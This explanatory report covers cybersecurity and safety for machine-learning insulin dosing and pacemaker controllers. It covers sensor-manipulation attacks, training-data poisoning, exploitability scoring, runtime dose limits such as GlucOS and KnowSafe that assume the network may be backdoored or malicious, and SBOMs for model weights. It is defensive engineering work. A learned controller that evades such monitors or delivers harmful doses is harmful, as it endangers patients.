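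Without an attack, the seven models had an average error of about 18.3 mg/dL (root mean square error, which gives large errors extra weight). The table shows how often the attack caused a false prediction of high glucose in the least and most affected patients.

| Actual level | Situation | Least affected patient | Most affected patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
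| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

The experiment mainly shows what can happen when a dosing system relies on an unprotected sensor. Every altered reading was in the high range, and a network that receives high readings should normally predict high glucose. A conventional PID controller would also increase insulin if it received the same readings. The experiment had no such controller for comparison, so its high success rates can't show that the learned model was more vulnerable.

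The researchers didn't calculate any insulin doses either. Because the fasting threshold was 125 mg/dL, moving a prediction from 120 to 126 would count as a success, although it would hardly change a dose. The paper's warning of potentially fatal overdoses is plausible for larger errors, such as moving a prediction from 60 to 250, but the success rate doesn't measure how many errors were that large.

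The difference between patients is the most useful result for a maker, because reporting only the average would hide those at greatest risk. The same attack, made when glucose was low after a meal, succeeded 28% of the time for one patient and every time for another. The researchers suspect that a richer history gave some patients a more robust model, but six people are too few to test this.

The team later tried to detect altered readings. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) added six patients and placed an anomaly detector in front of the prediction model. They ran the attack on all 12 patients and found that three were less vulnerable. They then compared detectors trained on those three with detectors trained on all 12.

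The smaller training set worked better for two of the three detectors. Recall (the share of altered readings that a detector catches) rose by 27.5% for one and 16.8% for the other, with little or no loss of precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The third detector caught every altered reading with either training set, so its only gain was needing 75% less data. *ROAST* (2026) continues this work on training detectors selectively.

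Two of the three less vulnerable patients had the highest proportions of normal glucose readings. A detector trained on people with well-controlled diabetes may detect false highs more easily, but it could also misclassify a real high as an attack in someone whose glucose is often high. The attack tool also targeted only the prediction model. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to fool both, and the maker should test the detector against such attacks before relying on it.

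There is less evidence for heart devices. For an ECG analysis product from CardioLogs, Elnawawy and colleagues found a published attack on the same kind of model and a known flaw in compatible heart monitors, but they didn't test the product. Mitra and colleagues used similar matching to conclude that 11 of 15 machine-learning devices were vulnerable to false data. The more concrete warning for the pacemaker whose recordings go to a classifier on a server is an ordinary error. According to a 2024 report to the FDA, the AI software for Medtronic's LINQ II heart monitor marked an episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, as false.

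### What recordings and simulators can show

The glucose experiments replayed recordings of real people, so the readings were realistic but couldn't change in response to a new dose. In real use, an overdose would lower the patient's glucose, and later readings would show the fall unless the attacker kept altering them. The recordings can't show whether the controller would then reduce insulin in time, because they contain only what happened after the doses the patients really took.

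A simulator uses equations to calculate how a virtual patient's glucose responds to insulin and food, so engineers can test a dangerous dose without hurting anyone. They can repeat the same simulated night with and without an attack, and compare a learned controller with a conventional one under identical conditions.

*From Prediction to Practice* (2026) shows why this ability to intervene matters. In ordinary simulated episodes, higher insulin delivery was correlated with higher glucose afterward (about 0.45 for both basal and meal or correction doses), because the controller gives more insulin when glucose is already high or rising. When the researchers changed the insulin deliberately and controlled the other conditions, insulin lowered glucose as expected, with correlations of −0.93 for basal insulin and −0.90 for the other doses.

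A model that learns only from the ordinary episodes can get the direction of insulin's effect wrong. In those episodes, each extra unit of basal insulin was associated with a rise in glucose of 65.5 mg/dL, whereas deliberate changes to the dose produced a fall of 11.5 mg/dL. The researchers do not claim that this confounding is the only cause of the errors they saw, or that a network can't learn the correct effect. But a network can predict glucose accurately in routine use and still be wrong about what a different dose would do. The low baseline error in the attack experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model was suitable for choosing doses.

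For the example maker, this is also a security problem. A false reading can push the app into a situation that is rare in its training records, where having learned insulin's effect backwards would do the most damage. The maker should include deliberate dose changes in its simulator tests of every release.

A simulator can't show how often attacks will occur or how much harm they would do to real patients. Its virtual patients vary only in the ways its equations allow, so they may leave out illness, a badly placed sensor or a forgotten meal entry. *From Prediction to Practice* notes that carbohydrates take time to work and that the help a patient gets depends on their living arrangements. A person who lives alone and sleeps through an alarm faces a different risk from someone whose partner wakes up. Simulation gives good evidence for comparing two controllers or ruling out a bad release,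 but weak evidence for a claim such as "fewer than one severe overdose per 10,000 patients".

### Scoring exploitability

The FDA wants risks scored by exploitability, before and after the maker adds its controls. For ordinary code, many companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the organization FIRST maintains. Version 3.1 calculates exploitability by multiplying four ratings:

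$$E = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$AV$ reflects where the attacker has to be, $AC$ how complex the attack is, $PR$ what access rights the attacker needs and $UI$ whether a user has to do something. A higher result means an easier attack, and the maximum is about 3.9. The full CVSS score also includes the attack's impact. Version 4.0, from 2023, replaced this formula with a lookup table but uses similar factors.

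Suppose the pump accepts unauthenticated commands from anyone within radio range. The attacker must be nearby ($AV = 0.62$), but the attack is simple ($AC = 0.77$) and needs neither an account ($PR = 0.85$) nor a mistake by the patient ($UI = 0.85$). The result is 2.8. Two experienced analysts would probably agree on this result, because each rating describes something they can check.

Suppose a patient poisons the training set by uploading false records from home. The attacker can be anywhere ($AV = 0.85$) and needs an ordinary account ($PR = 0.62$), while $UI$ stays at 0.85. The score is again 2.8 if the analyst rates the complexity as low, but falls to 1.6 if the analyst rates it as high ($AC = 0.44$). The right rating depends on how many false records it takes to change a dose. The maker has to find that number by experiment, because nobody can tell it from the code, and it may change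 with the next training set.

Manipulated inputs cause a similar problem. CVSS allows only two levels of attack complexity, but in the glucose experiment the attack's success rate ranged from 28% to 100% depending on the patient. It is better to score the two parts of the attack separately. CVSS can rate how hard it is to reach the input, for example through the Bluetooth link. Tests on the model can measure how often altered readings lead to a dangerous dose, both on average and for the worst-affected patients.

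Scoring each flaw separately can also miss dangerous combinations. Elnawawy and colleagues describe a glucose meter that lets an attacker change readings and a phone that only lets the attacker see data. The phone's flaw looks minor alone, but combined with the meter's, it lets the attacker choose false readings that fit the patient's recent meals and doses. The researchers also criticize CVSS for leaving out the number of people affected, which matters greatly when every patient's controller has the same weights.

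Severity needs its own measure. Elnawawy and colleagues proposed one in 2025 that multiplies the squared change in the prediction by a weight for the type of mistake:

$$R_t = S \times \left(y_t - f(x_t)\right)^2$$

Here $y_t$ is the prediction without an attack, $f(x_t)$ is the prediction with one, and $S$ ranges from 2, for normal glucose that looks low, to 64, for low glucose that looks high. Raising a prediction from 90 to 210 mg/dL gives $32 \times 120^2 = 460{,}800$, which is useful only for ranking. The researchers chose the weights without clinical specialists, so a maker would need doctors to set them. Measuring the change in dose would also be better than measuring the change in predicted glucose.

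Scores also go out of date. The FDA warns that a flaw usually becomes easier to exploit over a device's life, and it wants makers to assume the worst case before sale or justify a milder rating. A correct patch closes a flaw in ordinary code, but retraining a model might remove a weakness, leave it unchanged or create a new one. Espinosa therefore recommends that makers review the threat model as well as check performance whenever they retrain.

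The example maker would have to repeat the model's part of the scoring every quarter, while the scores for the Bluetooth link could stay the same until its code or the known attacks changed. The maker couldn't drop the old scores immediately, because some patients would delay the update. The FDA recommends assessing a vulnerability separately for each version still in use, so a flaw that retraining removed in October remains a risk for a patient whose phone is still running July's weights.

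## Setting fixed limits around the controller

A maker that retrains its model every quarter can't know how next year's version will behave, but it can restrict what any version can make the device do. Makers usually do this with a runtime limit, a fixed check outside the model that blocks unsafe commands or reduces them to a safe level, often with a simple backup controller.

### A small program between the model and the pump

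Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller that nobody has shown to be safe, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. In the insulin app, the neural network would be the high-performance controller, and the backup could be a conventional algorithm or just the pump's basal pattern. The monitor would check every dose command before it reaches the pump, and could pass, reduce or block the command, or switch to the backup.

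Engineers first proposed the design partly to safely replace the controller of a running system, a problem much like sending out new weights. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it because complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible. The design is meant to restrict the learned controller's authority rather than prove that the controller is safe.

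The monitor and the backup don't change when the model does, so the maker can offer the same assurances for them as for ordinary firmware. It can publish one hash for them, pay testers to attack them and prove mathematically what they do. A proof that no command above 2.5 units leaves the monitor holds for any output from any version of the model. This evidence stays valid after each quarterly release, as long as a weights update can't overwrite the monitor or its settings. But the proof doesn't show that doses below the limit are right for the patient, so each new model still needs its own tests.

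### Capping a single dose, then the total

Suppose a patient's glucose is 210 mg/dL, the target is 110, and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. The right correction is 2 units. After a bad retraining, the model outputs 3.14 units, which would lower glucose to about 53 mg/dL, a dangerous level. A cap of 2.5 units per dose cuts the excess from 1.14 units to 0.5, and glucose falls to 85 mg/dL, which is safe.

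The cap doesn't require the right dose or even the glucose level as an input, but it checks only one command at a time. Insulin acts slowly, so five minutes later the sensor still shows about 210, and a model that doesn't account for its last dose may propose 3.14 units again. The table shows the total delivered, without subtracting the small amount the body absorbs in the first 15 minutes.

| Reading | No limit | Cap of 2.5 units per dose | Cap plus a limit of 2.5 units active |
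|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.14 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Second | 6.28 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Third | 9.42 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 12.56 | 10.0 | 2.5 |

With only the per-dose cap, the patient receives 10 units in 15 minutes instead of 2, which could kill. The last column adds a cumulative limit based on insulin on board, the estimated amount of earlier doses that is still active. If $d_t$ is the dose at time $t$ and $L$ is the most insulin that may be active at once, the rule is

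$$d_t \le \min(2.5,\; L - \mathrm{IOB}_t)$$

and the monitor allows no dose when the right-hand side is zero or less.

This rule stops the rapid build-up but not a slow one. If the body uses up half of the active insulin in 90 minutes, the rule allows another 1.25 units, bringing the total delivered to 3.75. If the sensor is stuck at 210, this could continue all night. The maker could add a limit over a longer period, such as 2.5 units of correction insulin in any four hours unless the patient confirms more.

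Sun and Meseguer (2010), in *Distributed Real-Time Emulation of Formally-Defined Patterns for Safe Medical Device Control*, applied such limits to a real syringe pump of the type used to deliver painkillers. Their software limited extra doses to 30 seconds each, at least 10 seconds apart, with no more than three in three minutes. They requested doses continuously and weighed the liquid that came out, and the pump stayed within the limits in that run.

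Meals make insulin limits harder to set. A large meal can require far more than 2.5 units, so a limit on total insulin low enough to stop a faulty model would also block an ordinary dinner dose. One solution is to keep separate totals for meal doses that the patient confirms and doses that the model starts by itself.

### How GlucOS limits a neural network

GlucOS, the research system from Venugopalan and colleagues, sets its limit relative to a simple controller instead of at a fixed number of units. The researchers assume that the neural network may be malicious and may request any dose. Its weights might contain a backdoor, or someone might manipulate its inputs, for example by serving the patient carefully chosen amounts of carbohydrate in a restaurant. They also assume that the pump driver, which turns doses into low-level messages, may be malicious. The threat model excludes tampered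 sensors, tampered pumps and attacks on the phone's operating system, and so omits two of the main risks to the insulin app.

The limit rests on the idea that all correct dosing algorithms deliver the same amount of insulin over a long enough period, because food and the body's own glucose production determine the need. A good predictive model differs mainly in delivering some of it earlier. GlucOS therefore treats the network's extra insulin as an advance:

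1. Every five minutes, the network and a PID controller each propose a pump rate for the next 30 minutes.
2. The core software adds up how far the network has departed from the PID controller over the past three hours.
3. If the network is no more than three hours' worth of background insulin ahead, the pump follows the network.
4. Otherwise, the software trims the command to fit the limit.

For a patient who needs one unit of background insulin an hour, the network can get 3 units ahead of that need. Over any three hours, the surplus averages no more than the patient's normal background rate, and the body's own glucose production can gradually use it up. But if the network requested all 3 units at once, this patient's glucose could drop by as much as 150 mg/dL before that happened. Venugopalan and colleagues accept that a wrong prediction can still cause low glucose.

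Two further checks cover what the dose limit misses. One compares the driver's messages with the doses that the core software ordered. If they differ, it rejects further commands and switches the patient to manual control. The other sends a cancellation directly to the pump if the driver drops an order to cancel a dose, because insulin can't be removed once it is delivered.

The other check, which the researchers call a biological invariant, compares the actual change in glucose with the change the system predicts. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL per hour faster than predicted, the system stops insulin. If this continues for two hours, the system alerts the patient and hands over control. This could catch a problem that no software check would detect, such as a pump needle that has entered a vein.

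#### What the researchers proved

The trusted core is an iPhone app of about 5,100 lines. Its main dosing function has 25 lines, whereas the equivalent function in OpenAPS, an open-source system, has 1,192 lines and 63 settings and other inputs. Because the core is small, it was practical for the researchers to translate the dosing path and security checks into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and prove that they behave as specified. The researchers found and fixed nine bugs, all outside the core algorithms, in places such as the user settings, which interacted with the dosing code in subtle ways.

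They also proved that the biological invariant holds for the patient's true glucose level, provided that the sensor's error stays within the manufacturer's stated bounds. The proof doesn't cover false readings outside those bounds. It also doesn't directly cover the code on the phone, because Dafny can't generate Swift, the app's language. The researchers copied changes back by hand, nearly line by line, and tested whether the two versions matched.

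#### Tests in simulation and on people

Venugopalan and colleagues ran their simulations on 21 virtual patients and measured time in range, the share of time that glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Virtual patients | PID controller alone | Network alone | Network with limit | Share of the network's gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88.25% | 93.49% | 92.88% | 88% |
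| Adolescents | 81.98% | 85.23% | 82.38% | 12% |
| Children | 77.31% | 86.6% | 85.42% | 87% |

For adolescents, the limit removed nearly all the benefit of having a neural network. The researchers describe the loss in performance as slight, but that was true only for adults and children. A maker that reported only the overall average would miss the effect on adolescents.

They then simulated an attack in which the network requested ten times the right dose. Without the limit, time in range fell from 88.44% to zero and the virtual patients spent all their time with low glucose, which would probably have killed real people. With the limit, time in range was 78.22%, above the 70% that the American Diabetes Association recommends. This is strong evidence that the limit reduces the harm from crude overdoses. But time in range doesn't distinguish high glucose from low, so the result doesn't establish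 that GlucOS met its goal of less than 4% of time with low glucose. The researchers didn't test subtler attacks, in which a network keeps its doses just within the limit and times them to do the most harm.

Researchers tested the driver check by attaching a pump to a stuffed animal and altering the driver so that it added, dropped and changed commands. The check caught every manipulation and raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by one person.

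Of the seven people in the deployment, only one used GlucOS to deliver insulin. In a week with the network, this person's time in range was 97.2%, compared with 96.3% in the preceding period with the PID controller, and time with low glucose fell from 0.67% to zero. One week is too short to attribute such small differences to the network. The system used the PID controller's command 27.1% of the time, which is more informative because it means the limit was active in everyday use and not only in emergencies.

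The biological invariant failed 9% of the time over 90 days for the same person, but never for more than 65 minutes at a time. In the week that the researchers reviewed by hand, exercise explained all five of the longer episodes. A check that stops insulin this often needs a good reason each time. Exercise is a good reason because it makes the body more sensitive to insulin.

The other six people used only an alert that warned them up to 15 minutes before their glucose was likely to go low. Their average time with low glucose fell from 2.7% to 1.6% over two months. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking part in a study.

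### KnowSafe: a checker that is also a trained model

Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023) tried in *KnowSafe* to predict danger early enough to steer the patient away from it. One neural network forecasts glucose 30 minutes ahead, and another forecasts it two hours ahead. If either forecast leaves the safe range, a planning algorithm finds a path back that respects limits on how fast glucose can change. A third network then calculates the doses needed to follow that path. The researchers trained the networks with penalties for breaking medical rules, such as the rule to stop insulin when glucose is very low.

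The researchers tested the system by fault injection, deliberately corrupting the controller's values while it ran. The faults froze the glucose value or the dose, shifted it up or down, or set it to an extreme. Combining 14 faults with three start times, three durations and seven starting glucose levels gave 882 runs for each of 20 virtual patients, or 17,640 in total. Each run simulated a night of about 12.5 hours, without meals or exercise. In 6,545 runs, the fault pushed glucose below 70 or above 180 mg/dL. The researchers repeated those runs with KnowSafe and several alternatives.

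| Checker | Contains a trained model? | Hazards prevented | Runs that fell below 54 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations for glucose | No | 21.1% | 716 |
| Fixed medical rules | No | 50.9% | 370 |
| Networks trained without the rules | Yes | 52.7% | 66 |
| One network that replaces the dose | Yes | 85.4% | 39 |
| KnowSafe | Yes | 92.8% | 0 |

In the 11,095 runs where the fault did no harm, KnowSafe raised false alarms in 5.4% and never created a new hazard. The single network that replaced doses raised false alarms in 96.9% of those runs and caused new hazards in 21.3%. If ordinary nights resembled the harmless runs, each patient using KnowSafe would get about 20 false alarms a year. That is tolerable if the correction is harmless, but people may still learn to ignore the alerts.

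The fixed rules were at a disadvantage in this comparison because they specified actions such as "increase insulin" without calculating an amount. The comparison with KnowSafe also left out limits like the one in GlucOS. The results seem to favor a learned checker over fixed code, but 50.9% isn't necessarily the best that fixed code can do.

KnowSafe also lacks the main advantage of a fixed limit. The researchers trained separate networks for each virtual patient and tested them on the same kinds of faults used in training. They write that changes in the patient's body or settings require retraining. The example maker would therefore have a second model to secure and retest. It would be safer to let a learned checker warn the patient early and leave the final decision on each dose to fixed code.

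### Newer designs from 2026

*Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (Sarkar, 2026) describes a language model that controls insulin dosing in a simulator, with a fixed safety layer that limits its doses. The layer reduces any dose that would bring active insulin above the patient's cap. It also allows only background insulin when glucose is near low and falling fast, for example below 100 mg/dL and dropping by more than 2 mg/dL per minute.

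Limits on doses don't guarantee safe glucose levels, as the paper's results for virtual adults illustrate. The better of two language models kept glucose in range 73.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a conventional dosing method. But its rate of catastrophic failures, meaning glucose below 40 or above 600 mg/dL, was 1.60%, compared with 0.35% for the conventional method. The comparison isn't quite fair because only the conventional method knew about meals in advance. The data are also weak evidence because the paper describes them as "synthesized from simulated clinical metrics".

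*Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple formula for the backup controller. It gives more insulin as glucose rises toward the top of the safe range, and none in the lower half. The proof shows that glucose stays in range if meals, sensor errors and differences between patients stay within stated bounds. The weak point is that these bounds can be exceeded. The researchers set the limit on estimation error at three standard deviations, and about one in 370 normally distributed errors would be larger. A very large meal could also break the assumptions. The formula is small enough for a reviewer to check by hand, but so far the evidence for it comes only from simulations.

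### Where fixed limits fall short

How tight to make a limit depends partly on computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that limits worked out in advance take little computing power to run but are overly cautious, while limits recalculated for the current situation are looser but hard for small devices to compute. The researchers combined the two approaches on a machine that had to stay within one meter of its path, and the backup had to take over only briefly, about once per run. Moving from simulation to the physical machine required added safety margins for behavior that the equations had left out. An insulin pump maker should expect to need such margins too, because patients vary more than machines do.

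Withholding treatment can also injure patients. Venugopalan and colleagues warn that stopping insulin can be dangerous when glucose is already high and little insulin is active. An attacker who can't cause an overdose might instead trigger the safety check repeatedly, so that the patient gets too little insulin. The insulin app should therefore usually fall back to the basal pattern rather than stop insulin, and alert the patient if the fallback lasts more than an hour or two.

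The hardest problem is that the checker often depends on the same sensor as the model. In GlucOS, a falsely high reading raises the PID controller's dose along with the network's, so the network appears to be working properly. Zhou and colleagues assume that another system catches sensor attacks. When they tested KnowSafe with compromised readings and a separate detector, it prevented 88.7% of hazards instead of 92.8%, and the share of runs with low glucose rose from 0.7% to 3.5%. Limits that only count units of insulin avoid this weakness because they rely on the pump's delivery records. A maker should include at least one of these, even if a glucose-based limit performs better in normal use.

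A controller can also miscount insulin. Screven, Zhu and colleagues rewrote the dosing algorithm of Trio, an open-source insulin app, and found that the old version sometimes left pump events out of its insulin-on-board total (*A Principled Framework for Safe Algorithm Updates in Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, 2026). The old and new totals differed in 0.43% of calculations. The difference was large enough to matter clinically in 0.03% of calculations, or about one every 12 days at 288 calculations a day. A cumulative limit based on a total with missing doses would allow too much insulin.

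Fixing such a bug can harm patients who have adjusted their settings to how the app behaves. If the app has been underestimating insulin's effect, the same settings may cause an overdose after the correction. Screven and colleagues still recommend immediately correcting errors in factual quantities such as insulin on board, because every other decision depends on them. The fixed part of a controller will therefore need occasional updates, which the maker has to treat as changes to the therapy.

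### Can the same design work for pacing?

Pacemakers already use timers as fixed limits. One timer sets the lowest heart rate by triggering a pulse when no natural beat arrives. In *Security of Pacemakers using Runtime Verification*, Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues also describe a timer that sets the highest rate by delaying any pulse that would come too soon after the last beat. A learned controller could choose a rate between these limits but couldn't override them.

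In GlucOS, the safety logic took 19 milliseconds and the neural network took 2.2 seconds. These delays hardly matter in an insulin pump's five-minute cycle, but at 60 beats per minute, 2.2 seconds is more than two heartbeats. A network this slow couldn't time a pacemaker's individual pulses, but it could provide a suggested rate for the next few minutes and leave the timing to conventional firmware.

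A pacemaker's monitor can't simply block a doubtful command, because a missing pulse may be as dangerous as a wrong one. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016), in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*, worked out the theory for systems that can't pause. Their monitor must not delay, drop or halt anything. It must immediately replace an unsafe command with a safe one and leave safe commands unchanged.

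Sun and Meseguer tried the idea with a simulated pacemaker. Their software limited how long and how often the pacemaker could pace fast, so when they kept requesting 120 beats per minute, the rate came down after a while. This is the pacing equivalent of a cumulative insulin limit. On an ordinary computer, the software added delays that were mostly below 0.1 seconds and almost never above 0.2. They judged this tolerable, but at 120 beats per minute, a 0.2-second delay takes up 40% of the half-second between beats.

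*Securing implantable medical devices with runtime enforcement hardware* (2019) proposes putting the monitor in a dedicated circuit built for each patient. The researchers verified the design with a model checker, a program that searches for any sequence of events that would break a rule, and report that the monitor needs minimal extra time and power.

An independent sensor is easier to find for the heart than for glucose. Pinisetty and colleagues designed a wearable monitor that reads the heart's signals through the skin and has no radio link to the pacemaker, so hacking the pacemaker wouldn't affect it. But the monitor only sounds an alarm, and an attack on the heart's rhythm could succeed before anyone responded. The limits in the implant therefore have to provide most of the protection, and the wearable is useful mainly for slower problems, such as a rate that stays too high for hours.

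### Fixed limits and the FDA's advice on resilience

In its 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends that devices keep working safely during a cyber incident, and describes this resilience as a safety margin against vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet. The recommendations don't mention trained models, but a runtime limit serves the same purpose for a model whose faults nobody has found yet. Several of them translate directly into design choices for the insulin app:

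- Makers should protect critical functions even when an attacker controls part of the device, for example by isolating processes from each other. The dose limit should therefore run separately from the neural network, with settings that the network can't change.
- An authorized user should be able to restore a trusted default configuration. For the app, that means a stored basal pattern and dose limits that a clinician has approved.
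- Makers should specify how well each part works alone when communication fails, including for long periods. The pump needs a basal pattern that is safe for a whole night without the phone.
- Devices should notify users of abnormal behavior. If the monitor keeps trimming doses, the patient should know, and so should the maker, because a sudden rise after a release may point to bad weights.

The FDA also wants makers to weigh benefits and risks before a security response interferes with a device's normal function, and this applies to every rule that stops insulin.

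The example maker only partly controls where the limit goes. A limit on the phone protects against a bad model but not against malware that has taken over the phone. Zhou and colleagues recommend placing the checker in the last step before delivery, such as inside the pump, where it is harder to attack. Another company makes the pump, so the example maker would have to choose a pump that already enforces suitable limits on single and total doses, or persuade the manufacturer to add them.

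## Listing the components of a device that contains a model

US law requires an SBOM for every cyber device, and the maker can use it to quickly find which products contain a flawed component. This works well for the ordinary code around a learned controller but less well for the model, because an SBOM can meet the official minimum without recording the model's training data.

### What an SBOM entry contains

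*A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of an SBOM for deepface, a Python project. One entry lists a component's name (facenet-pytorch), version (2.5.3), author and license. It also includes an identifier, `pkg:pypi/facenet-pytorch@2.5.3`, which combines the name and version with the component's source, Python's public package index. A program can search for this identifier reliably even if people write the component's name in different ways.

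The FDA refers makers to an October 2021 document from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration for the minimum fields in a software bill of materials (SBOM). These fields include each component's supplier, name, version, identifier and dependencies, meaning the other components it needs. The SBOM must also show who wrote it and when.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, written with partners in other countries, replaced NTIA's 2021 list in July 2026. It raised the number of data fields from seven to 17, and the new fields include a hash and a license for each component. The FDA's guidance came out five months earlier and still uses the 2021 list. A device maker can follow the newer list for both CISA and the FDA because it keeps the older fields in some form.

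The FDA recommends adding:

- the level of support, such as whether the supplier still maintains the component or has abandoned it
- the date on which support ends
- every known vulnerability, with an explanation of how the maker found it, an assessment of its safety and security risks, and the controls that address it

### When a library flaw becomes public

Suppose the project behind the insulin app's neural-network library announces a flaw in all versions before 2.9.3. A malformed weights file could let an attacker take over the app. The example maker would:

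1. search the SBOM of every release still in use for the library's identifier, including cases where another component brings the library in
2. compare version numbers to find the affected releases
3. check whether an attacker could reach the flaw, which is difficult here because the app loads only weights with a valid signature
4. tell users the result and prepare a release with the corrected library

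The SBOM settles the first two points in minutes but doesn't help with the third. Di Penta and Scanniello (2025), in *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description*, note that existing tools generate SBOMs that list components and versions but leave the recipient to assess vulnerabilities. They added files in the VEX (Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange) format, which describe known flaws and whether an attacker could exploit them. Developers who gave feedback found the additions valuable.

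An SBOM is also useful when the flawed library isn't on it. According to CISA, the recipient should then be able to conclude that the flaw does not affect them. But that conclusion is safe only if the list is complete.

### The same SBOM before and after retraining

In October, the manufacturer in the example retrains the network on the summer's records and changes nothing else. The table shows a shortened SBOM for the two releases, with invented version numbers and hashes.

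| Component | Producer | July release | October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| App code | Example maker | 4.2.0 | 4.2.0 |
| Neural-network library | Open-source project | 2.9.1 | 2.9.1 |
| Bluetooth library | Pump company | 3.0.4 | 3.0.4 |
| Encryption library | Open-source project | 1.8.2 | 1.8.2 |
| Weights file | Example maker | 2026.07, hash 4be1… | 2026.10, hash c27a… |

For the library flaw, the maker needs nothing more. Both releases contain version 2.9.1, so both need the fix.

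In November, however, the maker learns that the sensor company's software has been recording some readings twice since August. It needs to know which releases were trained on those records, but the SBOM shows only that the weights changed. The SBOM would look the same if the maker had switched to a different base model, altered the training settings or let an attacker's false records through. The hash identifies the new file, but nobody can use it to determine what the training data was.

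Even the weights entry is optional under CISA's minimum. SBOM authors may leave out files that aren't code, although they may include security-relevant ones such as configuration files. CISA also defines a component's hash as the hash of an "executable component artifact", and the phone runs a library that reads the weights, so it doesn't strictly execute them. The example maker should list the weights anyway, because the FDA's definitions are better read as counting them as software.

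A maker may have to add its model's weights to the SBOM (software bill of materials) by hand. Many SBOM tools rely on records from package managers, the programs that install libraries, and a maker doesn't normally install its own weights that way. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) criticizes an evaluation method that likewise counts something as a component only if a package manager lists it.

### Formats with fields for models and data

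The two most widely used SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, can both record the missing information. SPDX 3.0, which the Linux Foundation released in 2024, groups its fields into profiles. The AI profile has fields for the type of model, its training, its limitations and its hyperparameters, which are settings that developers choose before training, such as the number of layers. The dataset profile covers how the data was collected and prepared, its size, its biases and whether it contains sensitive personal information. A relationship called "trainedOn" links a model to its data.

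CycloneDX, from the software security organization OWASP, has included a machine learning bill of materials since version 1.5 in 2023. If the example maker had started from a network it licensed from a supplier, the October weights could look like this, again with a shortened hash:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "dose-network",
  "version": "2026.10",
  "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "c27a…"}],
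  "pedigree": {"ancestors": [
    {"type": "machine-learning-model",
     "name": "glucose-base", "version": "3.1"}]},
  "modelCard": {"modelParameters": {
    "approach": {"type": "supervised"},
    "datasets": [{"ref": "training-data-2026-q3"}]}}
}
```

The "ancestors" field names the base model, and "datasets" points to a separate entry for the training data. The "formulation" part of the format can describe the steps that produced the file. If the maker filled in these fields, it could find the releases affected by the duplicate readings by searching for models trained on data from August or later. Most of the AI fields are optional, though, so a file can be valid without them.

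### Government work on minimum elements for AI

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published 50 minimum elements for an AI SBOM. The elements fall into seven groups and supplement the ordinary SBOM. For a model, they include the hash of its weights, the model it came from and its training methods. For a dataset, they include its origin, hash, statistical properties and sensitivity. Other elements cover data flows, security controls and performance.

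These elements are voluntary. The law firm Morgan Lewis suggests in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that following them could still help companies meet some duties under the EU AI Act. The French agency ANSSI expects the document to change as AI develops (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The working group considered a separate element for how much an AI system decides on its own. It left this out, noting that countries may handle the matter differently, including through safety requirements. The omission is significant for an app that commands an insulin pump.

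CISA helped write the G7 document but added no AI elements to its own general list two months later. It acknowledged that AI systems may have components the general fields don't capture and referred readers to the G7 work.

### What medical regulators ask for

The FDA's SBOM recommendations don't mention weights or training data, and EU medical device law doesn't require an SBOM. Much of the information about the model belongs in other parts of the manufacturer's file.

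| Information | FDA | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier, name, version, identifier, dependencies | **Required** as an SBOM; guidance sets out the fields | **Recommended** in general terms: track flaws in third-party components |
| Support level and end date | **Recommended** | **Not mentioned** as SBOM fields |
| Weights as a separate entry | **Not mentioned** | **Not mentioned** |
| Training data | **Recommended** in the 2025 draft, outside the SBOM | **Required** in the AI Act's technical documentation from August 2028 |
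| Base model and training method | **Recommended** in the 2025 draft, outside the SBOM | **Required** in the same documentation |

The table of contents of the FDA's 2025 draft also lists an example of a model card, a short summary of what a model is for and how well it works. A model card helps a person understand one release, but a maker needs machine-readable entries to search 20 releases for the same dataset.

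The push for AI component lists in healthcare comes partly from industry. Digital Health Insights reports that the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a US advisory body, is advocating an "AI Bill of Materials" for medical devices. The council published a guide to AI supply chain transparency in April 2026, according to its *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026). In 24x7, an adviser suggests that hospital equipment teams check a device's threat models and software bill of materials (SBOM) for the AI threats in AAMI's report CR515. But the SBOM may contain nothing about the model.

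### How complete and accurate SBOMs are

Wang and colleagues ran six SBOM tools on 3,287 public projects written in C/C++, Java and Python, then repeated the test a year later with newer versions of the tools, producing 55,444 SBOMs in all. On average, the tools agreed on only 7.84% to 12.77% of packages, depending on the language. They reported the correct license less than 20% of the time. Old and new versions of the same tool also gave different results, so a maker that updated its tool between July and October might see components appear or disappear in its SBOM when its code hadn't changed.

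How complete a software bill of materials (SBOM) is depends heavily on the programming language. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared SBOMs with lockfiles, which record the exact version of every library a project uses. The tool Syft found 43.78% of JavaScript dependencies and 100% of Rust dependencies, while Trivy found 32.71% and 83.85%. Both tools produced an empty SBOM when a project had no lockfile.

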